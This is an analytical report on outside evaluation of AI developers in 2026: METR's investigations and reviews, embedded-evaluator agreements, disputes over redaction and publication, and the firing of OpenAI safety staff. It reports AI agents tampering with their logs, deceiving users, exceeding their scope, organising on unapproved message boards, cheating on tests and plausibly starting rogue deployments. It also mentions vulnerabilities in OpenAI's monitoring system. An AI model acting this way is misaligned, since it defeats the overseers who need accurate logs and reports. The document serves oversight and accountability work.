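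METR's main protection was a statement on the first page that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the investigators' conclusions. If OpenAI had insisted on removing something important and refused to let the report acknowledge the gap, METR could have changed that statement, and readers would have known that something was missing. This is useful because a serious redaction would embarrass OpenAI even if the content stayed secret. But the investigators decide what counts as important, and the statement covers only information they had seen, not any transcripts OpenAI never handed over or any questions it never allowed.

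The investigators disclosed in a footnote that they knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive claims. METR had made a similar admission about its *Frontier Risk Report*, so the pressure on it seems to be lasting. The concern is reasonable, because the public would know less if a harsh report led every developer to refuse the next request. But a developer can exploit this concern without threatening anybody, and readers cannot tell which sentences the investigators softened because of it.

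The return visits are better evidence of good faith on OpenAI's part. If OpenAI had only wanted a favourable report, it could have stopped after the first two days, when the investigators had transcripts it had selected and had not yet found the tampering. Instead it gave them much fuller data, which helped them produce a more damaging account. It also raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* was less favourable about OpenAI's response as a whole, and described the company's investigation and announced changes as seemingly the least it could do.

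One reader thought that METR should have demanded the transcripts from the weeks before the attack and withdrawn publicly if OpenAI refused. Another argued more mildly that METR had some bargaining power, because OpenAI had already announced the joint investigation and a public withdrawal would have hurt it. A member of the team answered, accurately, that the root causes of the behaviour were outside the agreed scope, but this doesn't explain why METR accepted that scope. A better defence is that the public would have learned from a withdrawal that OpenAI was hiding something, but very little about its agents. By staying, the investigators could publish their findings and list in detail what they had not been allowed to examine.

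Critics also pointed to other industries. One wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that America's National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents. Heidy Khlaaf, who left OpenAI in 2021 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, made a related point in an article quoted by the institute's *After OpenAI’s Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash*. She said assessors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though those industries also care about their intellectual property. Her comparison counters the claim that trade secrets make outside access impossible. An assessor with full access could still agree not to publish secrets such as a training method. The terms at OpenAI restricted both what the investigators could examine and what they could publish, and trade secrets are a weaker justification for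 limiting what they could examine.

Nine days after the report appeared, Reuters revealed the agents' activity on the German wiki, which again raised the question of a broader pattern, a question OpenAI had excluded. The Next Web notes that company officials had learned of the activity weeks earlier, so they may have known while the METR team was still visiting. The investigators had come close to the same discovery when several OpenAI researchers told them that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. The investigators put this in a footnote because the terms did not allow them to look further.

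## METR's assessment of internal agents at four developers

The August investigation at OpenAI began only after a victim reported a break-in. METR had already tried a kind of outside review that didn't require an incident. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, it assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, and it published its *Frontier Risk Report* in May.

Outside assessors usually examine one model around the time of its public release, so they may never review a model that its developer keeps for internal use. A January 2025 post in METR's *Updates* argues that testing before release is inadequate because models can be dangerous before then. By the end of that year, according to its *Progress Report* (2025), METR aimed to assess the near-term risk of losing control of advanced AI across the whole industry. It therefore assessed companies rather than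 single models, and designed the assessment to be repeated at intervals.

### From private access to a public report

Each company first gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was progressing. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR also ran its own tests, using four of its own benchmarks, two from elsewhere and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight.

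METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public facts METR could publish, and METR wrote the public report within those limits. It sent them a draft a week before the planned publication date, to notify them rather than to ask for their approval, and made small changes in response to their comments.

The companies could therefore remove their own secrets from the public report, but they could not block it or dictate its conclusions. This gave METR more independence than some of its earlier agreements, which had required it to submit reports for approval.

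METR could test the models itself, but its knowledge of what agents had done in a company's daily work depended largely on what the company had noticed and was willing to share.

### Small rogue deployments

METR wanted to know whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means, motive and opportunity.

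The agents had considerable means. METR found that they could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. As for motive, agents that faced hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. The evidence on opportunity was mixed. The most advanced models still had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, which makes them easier to monitor, but the quality of the companies' monitoring varied.

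METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The summer's events fit this fairly well. OpenAI itself had started the runs behind the July attack, so they don't quite match the definition, but it had not permitted the agents to organise on a message board. The agents also left plenty of evidence in their logs, as METR would have predicted given how poor they were at stealth.

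The review took place too early to cover any of these events. METR's assessment window closed eight weeks before OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another on 12 May, and before any of the break-ins with a known date.

A regular schedule would shorten such gaps only if the reviews were frequent. If METR repeated the exercise every nine months and took two months to publish, a failure that began at a random time would start, on average, four and a half months before the next window and be reported two months after it. That total of six and a half months is longer than any known disclosure lag among the year's 14 incidents. Periodic review is better suited to conditions that last, such as a monitor that doesn't cover evaluations. If an outsider had asked OpenAI in February whether its monitor covered evaluations and had published the answer, OpenAI might have fixed the problem by July.

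### Where 44 incidents came from

As evidence of motive, METR collected incidents in which an agent had clearly acted against its user's intentions. An AI agent searched public documents for examples, and METR kept every individual incident described in enough detail. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an interactive chart that METR has continued to update, has 44 of them.

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
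| Anthropic's system cards (safety documents published with a model) | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies in the assessment, anonymously | 2 |
| METR's own tests | 18 |
| Outside users, victims or journalists | 0 |

Developers therefore supplied 26 of the 44, or 59%, and METR found the rest. Users may still encounter such behaviour despite the zero. Describing an incident well enough for METR's purposes probably requires knowing what the agent knew and tried to conceal, and a user who sees only the final answer rarely knows this. Public complaints therefore could not replace the logs for this kind of misconduct.

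Anthropic's count of 21 probably reflects how much the company publishes more than how its models behave, since Google and Meta contributed no public incidents. Readers who used the chart to rank the companies would penalise the one that had disclosed the most.

The total also cannot be used as a rate. In its own tests, METR found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, and after a quick review it kept only the 18 that seemed most interesting.

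METR scored each incident for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope. Each scale has four tiers, set by the level of oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers agents that stayed within the bounds of the task, and the highest covers those that resisted an active investigation or attempted shutdown. Claude Opus 4.7 then placed the incidents within their tiers. Seven of the 44 incidents involved Opus 4.7, which is a concern because GPT-5.6 Sol later described other agents' conduct leniently.

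The agent both overreached and deceived in 25 of the 44 incidents, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent in these incidents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its log. METR infers that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents.

That is true of these 44, but it is much less reassuring because METR drew them from incidents that somebody had already caught. An agent that successfully wiped its log would be missing from the system cards, the companies' private reports and the chart. METR acknowledges that companies may have failed to detect or report much worse incidents. By October it was warning, in a post listed among its *Updates*, that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

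### The price of cooperation

METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide "robust accountability". It made four concessions to the companies. METR could not make any company take part and wanted to be able to come back, which helps explain all four concessions.

The most serious limitation was that a company could withdraw for any reason, without METR telling the public, until it had approved the use of its non-public information. A company that disliked its private report could have withdrawn without the public knowing. xAI is not among the four participants, and readers cannot tell from the list whether it refused, was not invited or left partway through. METR offered this option because companies were agreeing to show an outsider their strongest models before they knew what METR would conclude, and some might otherwise have refused to take part.

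The second concession was about redactions. METR marked a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting a redaction, because every dispute used up some of the goodwill it needed for the next request. If its judgement was sound, no hidden fact would overturn the conclusions, but readers still can't judge how well supported those conclusions were.

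METR's third concession was to leave out some weak and marginal unflattering claims. It doesn't mention applying the same test to flattering claims. If it didn't, the omissions could make the overall picture too favourable, even though each is reasonable on its own. For example, if an evaluator starts with ten weak claims in a company's favour and ten against it, and drops six of the unfavourable ones to avoid conflict, readers see ten favourable claims and four unfavourable ones.

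Finally, METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. It reported that the quality of monitoring varied but did not say whose was worst, which is what a customer or legislator would most like to know.

Letting companies leave silently made this last concession almost inevitable. If METR had planned to publish a ranking, the company that expected to come last could have left without embarrassment. The next-worst would then have expected to be last, and could have left too. If the public knew which companies had started, people would take a departure as bad news, so even a company with mediocre results might prefer to stay.

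METR defended the terms mainly by pointing out that under them the four companies had given it more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than it had received in earlier engagements. The companies did this without an established template to follow. METR stood by its conclusions and called the pilot an excellent step towards a model that others could repeat, but said that later assessments should have clearer standards for what assessors and the public get to see.

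One reader was less impressed, commenting on the summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR doesn't depend on the companies for money, and in August it reported in its *Updates* commitments of about $71 million over six months. But it fears losing access, much as a paid auditor fears losing a fee, because without access it would have nothing to assess.

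The bargain was probably worth making for a first attempt, since stricter terms might have left METR with only two companies to report on, or none. Letting companies withdraw silently would be harder to justify a second time, because they now know what the process involves, and METR could prevent most of the harm by publishing the list of companies that agree to start.

### When the developer writes the report

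METR has also reviewed risk assessments that developers wrote themselves. The developer chooses the claims and the evidence, and METR judges whether the evidence supports the claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, suits this kind of review because its section on misalignment sets out eight numbered claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The section also includes a review by Claude, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so a review by someone outside the company would be useful.

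In an earlier round, on 8 May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report arguing that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it completely.

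METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests and partly because nobody had publicly reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. The lack of public reports is evidence only when the public can use the model, as it could with Opus 4.6.

METR reviewed two parts of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October 2026. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. After Anthropic gave feedback, the reviewers changed some wording but none of their conclusions. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

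METR had far more information for the second review, published on 5 November. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of its risk report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

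A companion report, based on the same access, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* says METR analysed internal data over about 11 weeks. METR also conducted about 15 staff interviews and concluded, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR's view of what might slow this progress changed several times as more detailed information arrived. A reviewer who stopped at the first batch of data would have published something different, which is a reason for caution about the lightweight review in October.

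| | Frontier Risk Report, May | Misalignment review, October | Automated research review and companion report, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Four | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| What METR saw | Internal models, raw reasoning, non-public information | Anthropic's internal report | Private report, internal data, interviews |
| Company's powers | Redaction | Redaction and veto | Redaction |
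| Material removed | Some, marked only if highly relevant | None | Most of the most informative evidence in the companion report |
| Main conclusion | Small rogue deployments plausible | Risk low, method questionable | Risk low, warning threshold plausibly crossed |

The number of redactions is evidently a poor guide to how open a developer is. In October Anthropic removed nothing from a review by reviewers who had seen only Anthropic's own report. In November it removed most of the best evidence from a companion report of about 100 pages, because it had shown METR much more. METR could at least tell readers that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

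Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would add to the risks that worried METR. The second reason deserves some weight, but the two reasons cover much the same material, and outsiders can't tell which one decided a given redaction. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and rapid progress may have appealed to investors. However, Anthropic let METR publish the less welcome finding about the warning threshold.

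These reviews contained specific public criticism of a named company, which the *Frontier Risk Report* had left out. METR published its objections to Anthropic's survey in the same month as that industry-wide report, which avoided comparisons. The drawback is that a developer receives such criticism only if it writes a detailed risk report and invites a reviewer.

Five days before the October review appeared, Anthropic announced a new arrangement under which it could not veto METR's findings, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Jurkovic and colleagues had begun their review under the older terms, which allowed a veto.

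It is unclear whether a second industry-wide assessment has begun. In May METR tentatively planned one for late 2026, but its *Updates* listed no second report by 5 November. The first took about three months from the start of the assessment window to publication, so another could be well under way. If METR has again let companies withdraw silently, the public may not learn which ones initially took part.

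## Embedded evaluators and the dispute over what they may publish

Each of METR's reviews in 2026 covered a fixed period or a single report and then ended. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on every leading AI company to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei 2026). The team would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how the company trained its models and how the finished models behaved.

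Amodei wanted AI companies to slow down so that safety work could keep up, and that requires a way to check whether a company that promised to slow down has done so. He pointed to banking, where regulators' supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. The comparison fits only partly, because a bank doesn't choose its supervisors or negotiate what they may report. Amodei said Anthropic would start without waiting for its competitors, and he asked governments to require the others to follow.

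### From a pledge to signed agreements

On the same day, Sam Altman called evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would adopt the approach as well, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document that Trump called "morally binding" but nobody can enforce. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that the companies pledged, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The accord contains nothing on how such reviews should work, and a company could probably keep this promise by hiring a consultant for a week each year, so it is much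 weaker than Altman's promise.

OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, including during internal use | Six people for four months; two public reports |
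| Goodfire | What happens inside models while OpenAI trains them | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; some public findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run only; a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, not yet agreed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models that OpenAI keeps internal |

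OpenAI said these agreements supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. As thezvi points out, the company didn't mention Altman's September pledge. Thezvi welcomes the agreements, since nobody forced OpenAI to make them, but argues that they fall well short of what Altman promised.

Anthropic gave METR employee-level access in October. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed making embedded evaluators one of five principles for future legislation.

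### What an employee can see

Most outside evaluators have had little time with a model. NPR reports that developers often give them only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra and received four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted states that they often need 20 business days or more. An evaluator embedded in the company for months wouldn't have to do all their testing in the last week before a launch.

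The term "employee-like" is vague because employees of the same company can see very different things. METR gave a more useful definition in October. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR ideally wanted evaluators to have the access of an employee who studies similar questions, including training code and the company's simulation tools. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded evaluators can watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and speak directly to staff.

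Employees also learn a great deal informally, by searching the company's files, reading old discussions and asking colleagues why a project stopped. An evaluator who receives only a list of approved documents can miss a problem because nobody thought to include the right one. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the Nightingale group that helped to uncover the German wiki incident, says that none of OpenAI's four assessors can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. She also says that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

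The agreements do cover some internal logs. METR can sample training and evaluation runs and monitoring records from the one large training run it is assessing. Apollo will test the claim that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert its safeguards during internal use. Such testing matters more for failures that the public cannot see. OpenAI's list of material for the first stage of Apollo's work includes its monitoring systems and "flagged behaviors". Apollo can use flagged logs to see what staff did about the cases the monitor caught, but it would also need unflagged logs to find what the monitor missed.

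If one unflagged run in a thousand contained serious misconduct, a random sample of 3,000 unflagged runs would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. If the rate were one in a million, Apollo would need about 3 million runs for the same chance, and a model would have to do nearly all of the reading. Access to logs therefore makes it practical to check for common oversights by the monitor, but much less practical to check for very rare ones.

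Amodei's first task for embedded evaluators was to verify that a company follows its own safety practices and commitments. As thezvi notes, none of the four assessments at OpenAI addresses this, which may be the largest gap between the pledge and the agreements. The assessments concentrate on models and the tests of those models, so an evaluator could complete all four without learning whether managers had ignored an alert. OpenAI replied to critics that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships, which is a fair defence of a pilot, but Altman had promised more than that.

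### What the companies fear losing

A developer may use months of computing time to learn that one way of training a model works and ten others don't. Anyone who reads the conclusion can remember it and pass it on without copying a file, and a competitor who hears it avoids most of the expense. A confidentiality agreement would let the developer sue, but suing wouldn't restore its lead, and the developer might never find out why a competitor had changed course.

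Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that AI companies feared evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. This fear is plausible because the field is small. It consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to NPR. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the systems assurance consultancy Adelard, said people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. An evaluator might finish at one developer and start at another the next month. Even a scrupulous evaluator who knows that an approach failed at the first company will find it hard to discuss it at the second as though it were new.

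Evaluators can also become targets for theft. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026), while the leading developers employ thousands and can spend far more on security. If four developers gave confidential files to the same small nonprofit, a thief could steal from all four by breaking into one organisation. METR seems aware of the danger, since one challenge it set AI agents in the spring was to hack METR's own infrastructure.

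The stolen information could be dangerous as well as valuable. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system and gave the company a 61-page report. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* says that they found several new vulnerabilities. Until OpenAI fixed these vulnerabilities, the report would have been as useful to an attacker as to the staff fixing them.

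The hardest secrets to handle are facts about risk that are also commercially valuable. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. For example, an evaluator might find that a new training method makes agents cheaper to build but also twice as likely to deceive their users. The public needs to know which method it is, so that other developers can avoid it or at least test for the problem. The company wants to keep the method secret, because a rival may accept the deception in exchange for the savings. There is also a safety argument for secrecy, since publication might spread the method to developers with weaker safeguards.

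Redacting a report keeps secrets from its readers, but the evaluator has already seen them and may later work for a rival. Developers therefore also have a reason to limit what evaluators examine.

### Escorts, secure rooms and declared redactions

The companies and evaluators have discussed several ways to reduce these risks, and OpenAI has already tried some. During the summer exercise, OpenAI accompanied the two outside researchers on site and gave them company devices that never left the premises. This largely removes the danger of a break-in at the evaluator's own office, because the files stay on the developer's premises. It also keeps the developer's own security in place while sensitive material is being read. However, the developer may be able to see what the evaluators search for and write down, so the evaluators would need private space for notes and drafts.

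Escorts make it harder for evaluators to copy or photograph documents, but evaluators will still remember what they read. Escorts also hear the questions that evaluators ask. An employee would presumably speak less freely about a manager's mistake while another employee took notes, so escorts make more sense when evaluators are reviewing source code than when they are conducting interviews.

Another measure under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This directly addresses the fear of leaks to rivals, but it could exhaust the supply of qualified people. Four teams the size of Apollo's would need 24 people. If each person worked for four months, then waited six months before the next posting, keeping all four teams staffed would take 60 people, more than METR employs. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods, so the length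 of the wait matters. The restriction would do less damage if it applied to individuals and let their organisation work for several developers. The organisation could then still notice when two clients had the same fault, provided its staff could compare findings without exchanging secrets.

Tiered access means giving evaluators more sensitive material only when their work requires it or when they have earned more trust. OpenAI bases access on what each evaluation needs. This keeps evaluators away from secrets irrelevant to their questions, but they often discover what they need only after they have started. Late in the August investigation, after OpenAI had agreed to supply much fuller data, METR and Redwood found that the agents had tampered with their logs. A tiered system therefore needs a quick way for evaluators to request more access, and preferably someone other than the developer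 to settle disagreements.

Redactions are harder to avoid, but a developer can let evaluators declare them. In the summer exercise, METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and to let OpenAI redact it, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. They said they expected more transparency in future. Apollo's terms are better. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and a reader's ability to judge them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its conditions and limits "meta-transparency" and says it is essential to the pilot.

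In the deception example, Apollo could report that one change in training had doubled the rate of deception and that OpenAI had removed the details. A regulator or journalist would then know what to ask about, but other developers would still not know which method to avoid, even though the redaction had been declared.

Transluce has a stricter limit. According to thezvi, it will examine some unreleased models but cannot publish results about models that remain internal. Its findings might be the only independent evidence about those models.

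### Who has the last word on a report

Editorial control goes further than redaction, because it lets a developer change a report's conclusions or stop its publication. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' two sources said that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

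Anthropic told Reuters that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. For new firms, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the firms learned how its models work and established a working relationship with it.

New evaluators may well misunderstand what they see, and letting Anthropic comment would help them avoid errors. But if Anthropic had to approve their reports, it could also block accurate ones. That power is hard to defend as a way of preventing mistakes, because it would apply to the firms with the least experience and the most to gain from keeping their relationship with Anthropic.

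OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Two weeks later, METR and Redwood described the terms of the summer exercise, which were an exception to that practice. Those terms predated Altman's pledge, so they don't show that he broke it, but they suggest that evaluators should get such assurances in writing.

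Reuters also saw a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing a company's confidential information without its consent. Technology companies routinely ask this of the firms they work with, and the clause is harmless for ordinary suppliers because nobody expects them to inform the public. But almost everything an evaluator finds about an unreleased model is confidential at first, so a company that interprets the clause broadly may be able to block publication without a separate right of approval.

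Under some arrangements, the developer and the evaluator share control over the published text. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its tests on Claude Opus 5.5, but METR approved the final text. METR could refuse a change it considered misleading, though readers could not see which changes it had accepted.

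### Accenture and the open letter

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes trying to make models misbehave, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic is funding Accenture's work directly but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

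Accenture also helps sell Anthropic's products. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide, and NPR describes its purpose as promoting the use of Anthropic's AI tools in businesses. A report that frightened business customers could therefore reduce Accenture's own sales, even if Anthropic paid Faculty nothing (a later section discusses paying auditors). NPR found no mention of the potential conflict in the companies' press releases.

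More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on the day of the announcement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports three minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence:

- no ownership or governance by a leading AI company;
- no other significant commercial business with such companies;
- no payment or other reward that depends on the findings.

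The letter also called for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. By October more than 200 researchers had signed it. Anthropic could fund Accenture directly without breaking the third condition, as long as the money didn't depend on the results. The joint business group is much harder to reconcile with the second condition.

Accenture is large enough to supply many evaluators, and losing one client would hurt it less than it would hurt a small firm. It knows how businesses use AI, which may help it recognise risks that a research group would overlook. The agreement is non-exclusive. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic planned to add other evaluators and that Accenture would do similar work for other developers. These are good reasons to use Accenture alongside others,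 but they don't make its reports on Anthropic independent by the letter's standard.

METR would meet the letter's commercial conditions more easily, but it has disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Excluding everyone with a friend at a developer would leave very few qualified evaluators, so it is more realistic to disclose such ties and keep the people concerned off the relevant reports. A company can, however, choose not to have a commercial partnership.

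### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on AI safety and alignment: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's inquiry.

OpenAI said all three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a 9 October statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote of "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described. They denied that the company had dismissed anyone for raising concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI also said that each had violated its policies more than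 once and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him for the way he communicated with METR. He said OpenAI gave him no details of what he had done wrong, and that talking to METR was his job. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said he believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied.

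Wang, by contrast, said that OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email, and that she had once needed that access for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it. Her account supports OpenAI's claim that the matter went beyond METR, but it doesn't establish whether the company would have dismissed someone less outspoken for the same lapse.

Neither side disputes that OpenAI dismissed the three employees or that contact with outside evaluators was part of the matter. They disagree about what the employees shared, whether they had permission, and whether the sharing was the real reason for the dismissals. OpenAI's October statements contained no details that would let an outsider decide. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi acknowledges that the company may have good legal and personal reasons for silence. METR, which might know what it received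 from Korbak, declined to comment to NPR.

The three published a letter on 8 October asking OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between its researchers and outsiders. They also wanted clear rules on how employees may work with external safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations.

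They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to withdraw from METR, but METR was among the four assessors OpenAI named in November. All three still objected to the November terms, according to thezvi. Balesni recalled that during his last week at OpenAI, he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, but nobody had a good answer.

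### What staff will tell an evaluator

Evaluators can request a log only if they suspect it exists. In August, OpenAI researchers told the METR team about improvised message boards dating back to May, which were outside the transcripts the team had come to read. Von Arx said that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. Someone who remembers an odd test result can save an evaluator weeks of searching, or point to a record that no search would have found.

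How much an evaluator learns depends heavily on how many employees are willing to talk. Suppose ten people know about a problem and each has a 20% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. If they decide independently, the evaluator has about an 89% chance of hearing about it. If fear of dismissal lowers each person's chance to 5%, the evaluator's chance falls to 40%. If the company also allows the evaluator to speak to only three of the ten, it falls to 14%. These numbers are invented, but they show how an evaluator could have excellent access to files and still miss something that many employees knew.

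Fear can have this effect whether or not OpenAI's account of the dismissals is true. The remaining employees cannot check it, and Balesni said in a post quoted by CNBC that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. His account is second-hand and he has a grievance. Still, employees who don't know what is allowed have good reason to avoid anything that might not be, and legal protection for whistleblowers helps only if they know that it covers the conversation.

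OpenAI's November rules are at least clearer. Apollo can speak to employees on an approved list, but if anyone else approaches its team, it must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people. This process protects employees who want permission to talk, but an employee who wants to report a manager's decision may not want the company to know about the conversation in advance.

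Apollo also cannot publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule is sound because employees can be wrong and publishing a rumour would be unfair to the company. A tip is still useful if it leads Apollo to a document that the access agreement lets it see.

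However, asking OpenAI to confirm a tip may reveal who gave it, especially if only a few people on the approved list knew about the matter. Apollo could reduce that risk by asking OpenAI to confirm several statements at once, including some it had learned from documents, so that OpenAI could not easily tell which came from a conversation.

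## Who exposes corporate fraud, and how auditors' pay changes their reports

There are too few AI cases to show how often employees stay silent for fear of being fired, or how much evaluators soften their reports to keep a developer's goodwill. Economists have measured similar pressures in other industries, where there are far more cases. One group counted who exposed corporate frauds in the United States, and another changed how auditors of Indian factories were assigned and paid.

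### Who brought 216 frauds to light

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, started with 2,171 lawsuits that shareholders filed between 1996 and 2004. Lawyers file such suits almost automatically when bad news hits a share price, so the sample should miss few important frauds at listed companies. They kept the suits against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, which left 501. They then dropped suits that courts had dismissed, settlements below $3 million, and cases where the company's own managers weren't the wrongdoers or couldn't have known the truth at the time, which left 216. Nearly all of these were settled without any admission of wrongdoing, so they are alleged frauds.

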